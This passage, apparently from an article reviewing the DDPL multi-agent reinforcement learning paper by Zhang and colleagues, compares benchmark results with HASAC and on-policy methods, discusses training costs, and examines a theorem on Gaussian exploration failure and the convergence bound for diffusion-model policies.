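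| Two robot hands passing an object | 532 | 18 | 669 | 10 million |
| StarCraft-style combat, 3 against 5 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 2.00 | 50 million |
| StarCraft-style combat, 6 against 8 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.97 | 50 million |

HASAC beat both on-policy methods in seven of the eight tasks. Its lead was only a few per cent for the ant robots but very large for the robot hands. With three seeds, the smaller differences are weak evidence.

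The paper gives step budgets for DDPL but not for the other methods, so readers cannot tell from the table how many samples data reuse saves. Training DDPL took one to eight hours per seed on a consumer graphics card. In the two-hand task, an update took about 3.7 milliseconds, compared with 2.6 for a version with simpler policies. Zhang and colleagues do not report training times for HASAC, HAPPO or MAPPO. On-policy methods may therefore still train faster in a fast simulator, where updates take most of the time. The number of samples matters more on physical robots, where each step is harder to collect.

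### A partial theorem for neural networks

DDPL builds on a method in which each agent multiplies the probability of every action by an exponential of that action's estimated Q-value. With exact updates and finitely many states and actions, the average squared Nash gap after K updates is of order n/K for n agents. With continuous actions, agents cannot store such policies exactly, so most implementations approximate them with a Gaussian.

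Zhang and colleagues prove that this approximation can make exploration fail. In their example, the reward has narrow peaks on either side of zero, and one of them occasionally leads to a far better state. The bell curve stays centred at zero and narrows with every update, so an agent finds the better state with probability at most 0.45, no matter how long it keeps collecting data. If all n agents have to succeed, the probability is at most 0.45^n, or about 1 in 3,000 for ten agents.

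DDPL replaces the bell curve with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into an action over several denoising steps. If each update is accurate to within δ in total variation distance, the average squared Nash gap is of order n/K + n²δ. The bound on δ² has one part that falls as the number of denoising steps grows and another that falls as 1/√m, where m is the number of actions the agent samples from its own policy in a given state.

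For two agents and a Nash gap of 0.1, these formulas require about 200 updates and a δ of about 0.0025, ignoring constants. Each update needs around 2.6 × 10¹⁰ sampled actions per state and at least 400 denoising steps. The experiments used 20 denoising steps. They also used a single gradient step per update, whereas the theorem assumes that training finds the best possible network.

Evaluating the sampled actions takes computing time but no environment steps, because the agent scores them with its own Q-network. The rate has no term for errors in that network, so it does not bound the number of environment steps. Such a bound would have to include the data needed to train the Q-network each time the partners' policies change, or the error from training it on older data.
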